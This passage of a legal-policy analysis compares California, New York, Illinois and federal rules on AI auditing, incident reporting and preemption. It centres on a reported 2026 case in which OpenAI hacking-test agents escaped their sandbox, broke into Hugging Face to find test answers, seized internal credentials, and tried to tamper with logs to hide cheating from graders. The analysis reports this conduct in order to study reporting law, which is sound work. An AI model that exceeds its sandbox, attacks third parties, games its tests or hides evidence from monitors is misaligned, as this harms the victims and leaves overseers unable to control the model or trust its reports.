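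In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws about AI auditors on the same day. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct audits covered by the law without registering. Registered auditors must meet independence standards, and the agency can remove those who violate the law. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements.

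Neither law revives SB 1047's mandate. SB 813 cannot be read to require any developer to undergo an audit, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers still have some reason to volunteer, because an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

SB 813 also shows that evaluation and auditing are starting to merge. Lawmakers defined an audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. But to earn the state's designation, an auditor has to show that it can assess the risks of the model itself, which is much closer to what CAISI does. One organization could eventually do both jobs for the same developer. That would save time, but if the organization misjudged a test, it might then have to audit a decision based on its own mistake.

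The agency estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill. The upper figure equals CAISI's annual budget. The state can recover some of the cost through registration fees.

Illinois now requires audits but has no state register of auditors. California will have one, though it does not require audits. The first Illinois audits can begin on the day California's designation criteria are due, a year before its registry has to open. Some of the first auditors may therefore start work before California has decided what qualifies an auditor, much as they would have under SB 1047. To limit repeated work, SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports and audits prepared for similar requirements, which might include Illinois audits.

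The White House accord of September 2026 also covers an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dropped its auditor would face little more than a possible Federal Trade Commission case. A company that honors the accord might be able to use one audit of its internal controls for both the accord and Illinois, if the auditor meets the state's independence rules and covers everything on the state's list.

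## Reporting a safety incident

An annual audit might uncover a failure many months after it happened. SB 1047 would have given the example company 72 hours to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident," the bill's term for the most serious events, to the Attorney General. The duty would have applied to covered models and any derivatives the company controlled, whether or not it had released them, with no exception for models being tested.

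### What counted as an incident

An event had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and it had to do so in at least one of four ways that the California Legislature listed:

1. a model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested
2. someone stole, misused or gained unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights escaped or got out by accident
3. technical or administrative controls failed critically, including controls on modifying the model
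4. someone used a model without authorization to cause or materially enable critical harm.

If the example company's model sends a customer an email that nobody asked for, the company doesn't have to report it. The model has acted autonomously, but the email doesn't increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. If a thief copies the model's weights, the company almost certainly has to report the theft, even if nobody has been hurt yet, because the thief can strip out the safeguards and use the model for anything.

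The 72 hours started when the developer learned of the incident, or when it learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. If a company's engineers found logs at 9 a.m. on a Monday that strongly suggested someone had copied the weights, and confirmed it at noon on Wednesday, the report would be due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the 72 hours had started only at confirmation, the company would have had until noon on Saturday, and it could have gained more time by investigating slowly.

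Lawmakers did not specify what the report had to contain, so a short notice might have been enough. They also did not require a second report once the company knew more.

### No announced federal duty

Under the 2024 agreements, federal testers could re-examine a released model after a safety incident, but NIST announced no requirement that developers report incidents to them.

Nothing made public since then adds a reporting duty. NIST mentioned no incident reporting when it announced the agreements of May 2026, the scheme in the June executive order covers access before release, and the White House accord of September is voluntary. The government could have agreed on a reporting duty in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in early August that officials and companies were working on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers criticized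 the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to keep them off the internet, but they got online anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

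About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to its technical report, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved. It published the news the next day. If SB 1047 had been in force, OpenAI would have had at least a reasonable belief by 20 July that a safety incident had occurred, and its report would have been due no later than 23 July.

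That assumes the event was a safety incident. The training costs of the two models aren't public, but both were very probably covered models. The four ways apply unequally:

- The agents acted autonomously, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked them to hack, however, so a lawyer could argue that they carried out the request by unwelcome means.
- No public evidence shows that the models' weights escaped or that anyone stole them.
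- OpenAI's controls were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and failed to. This is the best fit.
- No critical harm occurred, so the fourth way is out.

The general condition is harder to apply. Hugging Face suffered a real loss, but nothing near $500 million, and the agents seem to have sought only test answers. One could argue that the incident revealed an existing danger without increasing it. OpenAI also measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's public setup.

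The better argument is that the risk rose while the agents were loose. For several days, capable hacking agents without their usual safeguards had internet access and stolen credentials, and nobody at OpenAI was supervising how they used that access. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like a small example of SB 1047's third kind of critical harm, which was serious criminal conduct by a model with little human oversight.

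State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. A careful company would have reported it anyway, since a short notice takes little work and failing to report an incident that met the definition would have been a violation.

### When the clock could have started

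OpenAI's staff had noticed trouble long before 20 July. The company's own account gives several earlier dates on which the 72 hours might have begun:

| Date | What staff knew | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents had used the internet without permission and were leaving messages for each other | 29 May |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity came from agents in a hacking test | 30 June |
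| 5 July | Someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | 8 July |
| 19 July | Unexpected behaviour in the hacking test had set off a new alert | 22 July |
| 20 July | The agents were probably involved in the Hugging Face intrusion | 23 July |

The case for the May date is weak. A model that visits websites it shouldn't has bypassed a control, but that alone hardly shows a greater risk of mass casualties. On 27 June the on-call staff decided the test could continue, which suggests they didn't think they had seen anything serious.

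By 5 July the case for reporting was much stronger. Responders had found a serious compromise, taken the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A report on those facts would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, after making some repairs.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. That might not have helped it under SB 1047, because the reporting period began when "the developer" learned the facts, and courts usually treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

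A report on 8 July probably would not have stopped the intrusion by itself. The bill gave the Attorney General no power to halt a test without going to court, and three days is very little time to understand a technical notice and persuade a judge. The reporting duty would more plausibly have helped inside the company, because someone senior would have had to ask what the agents were doing in order to decide whether the events of 5 July were reportable.

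These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were, though. A large company's security staff see many alerts, and most turn out to be harmless. If every odd alert during a hacking test were reportable, the Attorney General would receive many reports and would probably stop reading them closely.

Axios reported that on 19 July, the day of the alert, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. This might have been a safety incident even without Hugging Face's involvement. The bill required a report of "each" incident but gave no rule for deciding whether connected events were one incident or several.

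### What the two governments learned

Federal law enforcement first heard about the intrusion from the victim, Hugging Face. The company said on 16 July that it had already reported the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, found that the FBI knew of the hack before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible. OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them, and the FBI declined to comment.

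OpenAI's own contacts with the government are less clear. An unnamed person quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said the company had been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach. A spokesperson confirmed that the company had spoken to law enforcement and "other government authorities", but did not name them or give dates. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July and was monitoring the situation.

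None of these accounts mentions CAISI, the federal body that tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI may well have told CAISI about the intrusion, since the two had worked together for almost two years, but the public can't tell whether it did so before the intrusion was in the news.

In response, two representatives, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a company loses control of a model, according to The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI's ‘rogue’ AI incident*. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 31 July. Members of Congress have also demanded key records from the company, with little success by September, according to Mission Local.

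Some federal agencies later learned of related activity because it had affected them. In September OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of outside organizations about potentially harmful behaviour by its models during training and testing. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites press reports that those affected included the Commerce Department (CAISI's parent department), the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

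California's emergency officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said it "did not meet the threshold." OpenAI could still have filed a report, which the state would have kept confidential, but nothing public shows that it did. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced a separate investigation. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and several other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

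### Why SB 53 did not apply

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so those three did not apply.

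The fourth kind of incident occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The behavior must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but no injury is required.

Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the phrase about what the evaluation was designed to elicit would have no purpose if the exception covered every evaluation.

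They were also unsure in July whether the agents had deceived anyone. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, makes it easier to argue that they had. It describes models that tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. OpenAI said the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately received, and it found little evidence that the models had tried to fool human reviewers.

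Snow had spoken 16 days before that report came out. It isn't public whether Cal OES reconsidered, but it later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The agency could still reasonably hold that the intrusion did not demonstrate *materially* increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. SB 1047 required only that an incident demonstrably increase the risk, with no minimum size for the increase.

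The other differences appear in section 22757.13 of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Who must report | Developers of covered models | All frontier developers, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold |
| Deadline | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery |
| Emergencies | No shorter deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
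| Contents | Not specified | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| Updates | Not mentioned | Allowed but not required |
| Public records | No specific exemption for incident reports | Exempt |

A developer too small to need a safety framework under SB 53 therefore still has to report critical safety incidents.

Cal OES must review the reports developers submit, and it or the Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From 2027, Cal OES will publish an annual summary with anonymized, aggregated information. It may also designate an equivalent federal reporting standard that developers can use to comply.

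SB 53's confidentiality rules are an improvement on SB 1047, under which a journalist could have requested an incident report and a company would have had to rely on general exemptions to keep technical details out of it. OpenAI told a software supplier about one serious flaw on 6 July, and a report due on 8 July might have described it before the supplier's customers had time to protect themselves.

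Whether reports should go to Cal OES or the Attorney General is harder to judge. Cal OES has experience with emergencies and does not sue companies, so developers may speak to it more freely. The Attorney General can investigate and sue, which makes a report more useful, but developers are also more likely to have lawyers review it first.

### Several clocks at once

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced a deadline of 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. Illinois has its own reporting duty. Neither state's law was in force at the time of the intrusion, and SB 1047 never was, but the same dates show what a developer would face if several such laws applied together. Assume that the Hugging Face intrusion met every definition and that OpenAI reached the necessary state of knowledge on 20 July:

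| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| SB 53, if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 21 July |
| SB 1047 | 23 July |
| New York, on the announced deadline | 23 July |
| SB 53, otherwise | 4 August |

For one incident, the company would file two reports with different California offices and another with New York, besides whatever Illinois required. Each needs only a few facts, so writing them wouldn't take long, but keeping them consistent would take more effort. The company would learn more between 23 July and 4 August, and the later report might contradict the earlier ones unless it corrected those as well.

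The reporting clocks would also start at different points. SB 1047's could start on a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, SB 53's starts on discovery, and New York's, as Hochul described it, starts once the company has made a determination. If OpenAI had formed a reasonable belief on 20 July but made a formal determination on 22 July, its report would have been due on 23 July under SB 1047 and on 25 July in New York. A company would probably work to the earliest deadline and send everyone the same notice.

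As far as is publicly known, the federal agreements add no deadline to this list. A company would still have to report incidents to the states, regardless of when or whether it told CAISI.

### Early notice or a full account

Early reports are often wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published an announcement that resembles what it would have told the Attorney General two days later, and it had to correct that announcement within a week. OpenAI had described the second model as "pre-release", which suggested an upcoming product. On 28 July it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July the company found another version still running.

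The August report revealed the warning signs from May and June. In September OpenAI said that it had at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but had since realized that the models were resorting to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Someone who read only the first account might have concluded that OpenAI needed better network security and missed the problem with how it trained its models.

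Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, a report on 4 August could have been somewhat more accurate because it could have included the corrections made in late July. It could not have drawn on the technical report, which came 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

Waiting to report an incident also has drawbacks. The companies whose systems the agents had reached could not protect themselves until someone told them. Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so a prompt warning might have led other developers to check their tests sooner. Early notice also lets officials ask a company to preserve its records before anyone deletes them.

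Arnold and Llerena object to requiring developers to prove too much before they must report an incident. A company often can't know whether a model acted deceptively, or how much an incident increased catastrophic risk, until it has investigated. Reports are meant to produce that information. They suggest that where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, the law could require only a simple notice at first and a thorough report afterwards. They also want agencies to be able to decide what reports must contain and to investigate.

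A quick notice followed by a fuller account seems the best arrangement, but neither California bill requires both. SB 1047 would have required the quick notice but not the fuller account. SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports but does not require them to. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues were still urging California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

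The Hugging Face case also shows why a voluntary account, however long, is a poor substitute for a required one. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, study what its agents had done, and they published their findings. But the company limited the study to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed trouble in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked, Mission Local reported. A state could have required answers on those points.

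But a single later deadline would not be enough. If the full report had been due 60 days after 20 July, OpenAI would have filed it on 18 September, a week before it announced that dozens of other organizations had needed warnings. A duty to update the report whenever the company learns something important would have covered those organizations.

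## Fitting state duties to federal guidance and law

If SB 1047 had become law, the example company would have dealt with federal testers and California officials over the same model. The two sets of demands could have related to each other in three ways:

- They complement each other when each does something the other can't. Federal staff can attack a model with classified knowledge of real threats, and a state can take a company to court.
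- They duplicate each other when the company has to do the same work twice, for example by writing up one hacking test in two formats.
- They conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. If a federal contract forbids the company to show anyone a report and a state law orders it to hand that report over, no amount of work will satisfy both.

Complaints about a "patchwork" of state laws tend to confuse duplication with conflict. A quick test is whether more staff would solve the problem, as they would for duplication but not for conflict. Matt Schruers, the trade association head on the panel that Keith covered, gave an example that is close to conflict. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. Similar examples are harder to find among the frontier safety laws. California, New York and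 Illinois even define a reportable incident in the same words.

### The connecting clauses of SB 1047

The California Legislature included several provisions to fit the state's duties around federal work:

| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Section 22603(i) | Developers must consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, NIST, the state's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setters |
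| Section 11547.6(e) and (f) | State audit rules and state guidance must "at a minimum" be consistent with guidance from the institute and NIST |
| Section 22603(j) | A developer's duties give way where they "strictly conflict" with a federal contract |
| Section 22608 | The bill's duties add to those in other laws and replace none of them |
| Section 22609 | The chapter does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it |

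Developers had to "consider" federal guidance but did not have to follow it. If NIST had recommended repeating biology tests every three months, the example company could have chosen six months, written down its reasons and still complied with section 22603(i). The choice might have hurt the company later if the Attorney General had argued that a careful developer would have tested more often.

California's own agencies had less freedom, since "at a minimum" suggests that they could go further than federal guidance but not against it. If the guidance called for auditors to check a quarter of a company's test records, a state rule requiring half would have been consistent with it, because an auditor who checks half has also checked a quarter. But a state rule requiring auditors to keep copies of a developer's security files for five years would have conflicted with guidance never to copy them.

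These provisions would probably have prevented most direct contradictions over audits. But they concern the institute's guidance, and none of them mentions its tests, which were the subject of the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Section 22608 made duplication more likely. A company that had already reported a stolen model to a federal agency would still have had to report it to the Attorney General, even if the two reports were identical.

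Section 22609 would have changed little, since federal law displaces conflicting state law whether or not the state agrees. But together with a separate severability clause, it showed that if one duty was lost, the others were meant to remain in force. If Congress had taken over incident reporting, the example company would still have needed a safety protocol and an auditor.

### Whether a memorandum is a contract

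The exemption for federal contracts would have mattered most to companies that sell to the government. Suppose the Defense Department buys the example model on terms that forbid the company to log what the model does on military networks. The state duty to make a model's actions traceable would strictly conflict with those terms, so it would not apply to the military product. It would still apply to the version the company sells to hospitals, because section 22603(j) kept the duties in force for every use outside the federal contract. The exemption covered only section 22603, so employees on the military project would have kept the whistleblower protections in section 22607.

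If the 2024 memoranda are non-binding, they probably aren't contracts in this sense. A non-binding promise also seems unable to conflict strictly with a law, since the company can break the promise without legal consequences.

A binding confidentiality clause might be different. Section 22603(j) referred to "a contract with a federal government entity" and did not limit this to purchases. However, it exempted "products or services", and a test report is not obviously either.

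Suppose such a clause bars the company from giving the testers' report to anyone outside the federal government, and the state auditor asks for all the evidence behind the company's decision to release. If the company relied only on its own tests, it can hand those over without conflict. If it relied on the federal report, it has a reasonable argument that the auditor's right of access gives way for that one document.

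Federal officials could avoid the problem by adding a sentence to each memorandum that permits any disclosure a state law requires. The memoranda are unpublished, so the public can't tell whether they already contain such a sentence.

### Guidance from an agency that changes

SB 1047 named the "U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" and did not mention a successor. The institute has since been renamed twice. A court would probably have treated CAISI as the same institution, particularly as legislators asked courts to construe the act liberally. The bill also named NIST, CAISI's parent body, so CAISI's guidance would arguably have counted as NIST guidance.

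The change of mission is more difficult, because California would have tied its audit rules to federal guidance that it didn't control. If federal officials had withdrawn the guidance, the state could have written its rules without it. If they had weakened it, California could have stayed stricter. But if they had told auditors not to question a developer's decision to release a model, a state rule requiring auditors to examine that decision would have contradicted the guidance. The Government Operations Agency, which would have had to issue audit rules every year, might then have had to drop the requirement.

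A federal agency with no power to preempt state law could therefore have narrowed California's audit rules by publishing guidance. The damage would have been limited, because the statute itself required the safety protocol and the 72-hour reports and banned dangerous releases, regardless of federal guidance. Legislators could have removed the risk by referring to guidance as it stood on a fixed date, but guidance on frontier AI soon becomes outdated.

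### What Altman, Wiener and Newsom argued

None of the three main public positions of 2024 was really an argument that the two systems conflicted.

When Sam Altman said it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", he expressed a preference about who should test models. He did not identify any state duty that would stop OpenAI from cooperating with federal testers. His remark is equally compatible with wanting California to set duties while federal staff test models and with wanting California to stay out. OpenAI's later lobbying suggests that it already leaned towards keeping California out. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet all opposed SB 53 and said they preferred uniform federal rules.

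State Senator Scott Wiener made the clearest case for having both voluntary agreements and mandatory duties. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he called the large companies' safety commitments "admirable" but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He concluded that the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", which is slightly overstated, since ordinary liability law already applied to them.

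Wiener was right about enforcement. The second half of his claim is less certain for testing, because federal and British testers found serious flaws in 2025 and the companies fixed many of them, though no law required the testing or the fixes. His argument is stronger for published safety plans, which several companies later weakened. This supports using both a law that holds companies to a minimum standard and voluntary testing that finds problems a state without expert testers would miss.

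In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) wrote that the institute was developing guidance on national security risks "informed by evidence-based approaches", and he listed this among several efforts to ground AI policy in science. He didn't mention that the bill required developers to consider that guidance and the state to remain consistent with it.

Newsom disagreed with people who thought California had no role in the national security side of AI. He said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and he did not argue that federal testing made a state law unnecessary. He objected to the bill's design. He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a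 model was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

The complaint about size has some merit, because the $100 million threshold would have exempted a dangerous model that cost less than that to train, even if a capability test could identify it. The complaint about high-risk settings is weaker, because a model that can help design a bioweapon is dangerous wherever a customer uses it.

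Wiener replied that Newsom seemed to think the bill both went too far and did not go far enough, but he welcomed the governor's agreement that California had a role to play. The two disagreed about what the state should require and when, but hardly at all about whether it could act alongside the federal government.

### Counting federal compliance as state compliance

States can reduce duplication by accepting compliance with a federal rule instead of requiring compliance with their own. California's 2025 expert report, which shaped SB 53, allowed for this approach. It recommended that state policies keep open "critical pathways for federal action that provide a comparable degree of protection to consumers", as quoted in Government Technology.

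SB 53 gives developers a narrow option to meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard once Cal OES has designated one. In late 2026, there was no obvious candidate.

In 2025, OpenAI reportedly made the much broader proposal that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had a testing agreement with the federal government. SB 53 did not go that far.

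The example company illustrates the difference between the two. If Cal OES designates a federal rule requiring a report within ten days, and thieves then steal the company's model, the company files one report with the federal government and does not have to file another with the state. The state has already compared the two standards, and the federal report serves the purpose of the state law.

Suppose California had accepted a federal testing agreement as full compliance with SB 1047. A company could then sign one, hand over its model three days before release and get a few comments. It would be complying with state law even if it had no written safety plan and wouldn't tell anyone if the model's weights were stolen, because the federal agreement doesn't cover safety planning or incident reporting.

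Under the broader proposal, a regulator would not need many technical staff of its own. Companies would have a strong reason to sign federal agreements, and the state would benefit indirectly from classified tests that it could never run. But the state would be relying on agreements whose terms it might not be allowed to read and that a company may be free to leave. The federal agency could also change its priorities without consulting California.

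The state could take a middle course, which seems better than either extreme, and accept a completed federal test as evidence for its own testing requirement if the company says which version the testers had, for how long and in which risk areas. The company would still have to meet its other duties, which an agreement about access wouldn't satisfy. This would remove most of the repeated technical work, though it wouldn't help much with classified tests.

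Updating state law can also keep the two systems aligned. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to recommend changes every year based on new technology, public input and international standards. This process is looser than SB 1047's consistency rule and avoids giving a federal agency control over what California requires.

### Why a voluntary agreement displaces no state law

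The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, which allows Congress to preempt, or displace, state rules. Congress can do this expressly, by writing that states may not regulate a subject, or by implication, for instance when a company can't obey both a federal and a state statute. Federal regulations can also preempt state law if Congress has authorized them.

A memorandum between CAISI and a company creates obligations for the signatories at most. It is not a statute or regulation, and it can't normally release the company from a state law. Congress could pass a statute giving such agreements that power, but no statute sets out CAISI's role in them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), said that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies".

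The same reasoning applies to the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. A developer that finds the framework hard to combine with a state duty can decline to take part, so the framework never forces it to break one law to obey another.

A state law will ordinarily prevail if it conflicts with a voluntary agreement, but the conflict could damage cooperation between companies and the federal government. If a state required companies to publish everything they learned from federal testers, the requirement might well be valid, but companies or the government might respond by ending the tests. A legislature that values federal testing therefore has a practical reason to avoid such conflicts, though not a legal one.

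### Executive Order 14365

Opponents of state AI laws have tried several times to get something stronger than a voluntary agreement. The first major attempt was a budget bill provision for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on 1 July 2025.

President Trump tried a different method that December, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Executive Order 14365 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving a federal broadband program's funds for purposes other than building networks.

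Neither measure repeals a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid, and the funding condition makes it more expensive for a state to keep its law. A developer that stopped following SB 53 because of the order would still be violating SB 53.

The order quickly met resistance. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The article described the administration's push as stalled by June 2026. The order doesn't seem to have deterred California, New York and Illinois, which all now have frontier safety laws. Illinois passed its law after the president signed the order.

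In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would create a "minimally burdensome national standard", in effect acknowledging that it needed Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law on 4 June, two days after Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary reviews. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. States could still have regulated how people used AI. The draft would also have written CAISI into law and given it $300 million over three years, or about ten times its current budget each year.

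The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the rules on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the act would create a uniform national standard and prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Developers would have duties that grow with their size, and the Commerce Department would license independent organizations to assess the largest developers.

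The preemption clause in Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchases. An attorney general could presumably still sue an AI company under a law that applies to every business.

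The word "new" could mean obligations that states create after the act passes, which would spare SB 53. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. The June draft's three-year limit does not appear in section 9 of the July text, although a Utah legislator on the December panel criticized the proposed act's "three-year preemption provision."

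If SB 1047 were in force, section 9 would displace a strange selection of its duties:

| Duty under SB 1047 | Effect of section 9, read literally |
|---|---|
| Publish the safety protocol | Displaced, as risk disclosure |
| Send the Attorney General a statement of compliance | Displaced, as risk disclosure |
| Retain an annual auditor | Displaced |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Displaced |
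| Secure the model and be able to shut it down | Not displaced |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Not displaced |

California could no longer ask a company for an audit report, but it could still forbid the company to release its model. The sponsors may not have intended this. The exception for laws on using AI suggests that they wanted to block state duties on how companies develop or release models, and a court might give weight to that intent. But they wrote the clause to match the subjects of existing state laws, none of which bans dangerous releases, so it fits SB 1047 poorly.

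The act would also leave a gap for smaller developers, because it would require audits only from companies that had spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. If the example company had spent $400 million in total, it would have to publish a report about its model but would not need a federal audit. The ban on state audit laws has no size limit, so California couldn't require the annual audit that SB 1047 would have required.

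Under the bill, states would lose the power to write these rules but gain access to information that most of them cannot now collect. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and then sue developers that broke the federal rules, for penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the US Attorney General sued first, the state would have to wait. This is a good bargain for a state with no frontier law, but California would be giving up more.

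### Changing the clause to a floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would leave state laws in force if they are more protective than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision had no published text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not signed on to it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that he had hoped for a hearing on the original bill in November and a floor vote on the wider package in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session starts in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

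Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which helps Trahan's version. But their majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Trump has opposed new restrictions on AI, so a federal floor that lets California go further probably needs some Republican support.

A federal floor is easy to apply when state and federal rules differ in only one respect. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, a state's 48-hour deadline would stand, but SB 53's 15-day deadline would not. A floor is harder to apply when the rules differ in several respects. Suppose a state required reports within 48 hours but only after somebody was hurt, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses. Each rule would be more protective in one respect. Congress would have to specify whether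 to compare whole laws or individual requirements, and who makes the comparison.

Companies would also still have to comply with every stricter state's rules. Broadband Breakfast raised a question for Schruers, whose association wants a single national standard, about whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. It largely would, because a federal minimum replaces only the weaker state rules, and a company that already meets the strictest state's rules gains little from losing the others.

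How much that matters depends on how many state laws there are and how much they differ. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The count covers AI legislation of every kind. Only three states have comprehensive frontier safety laws, and those laws are very similar, so unifying them would save far less.

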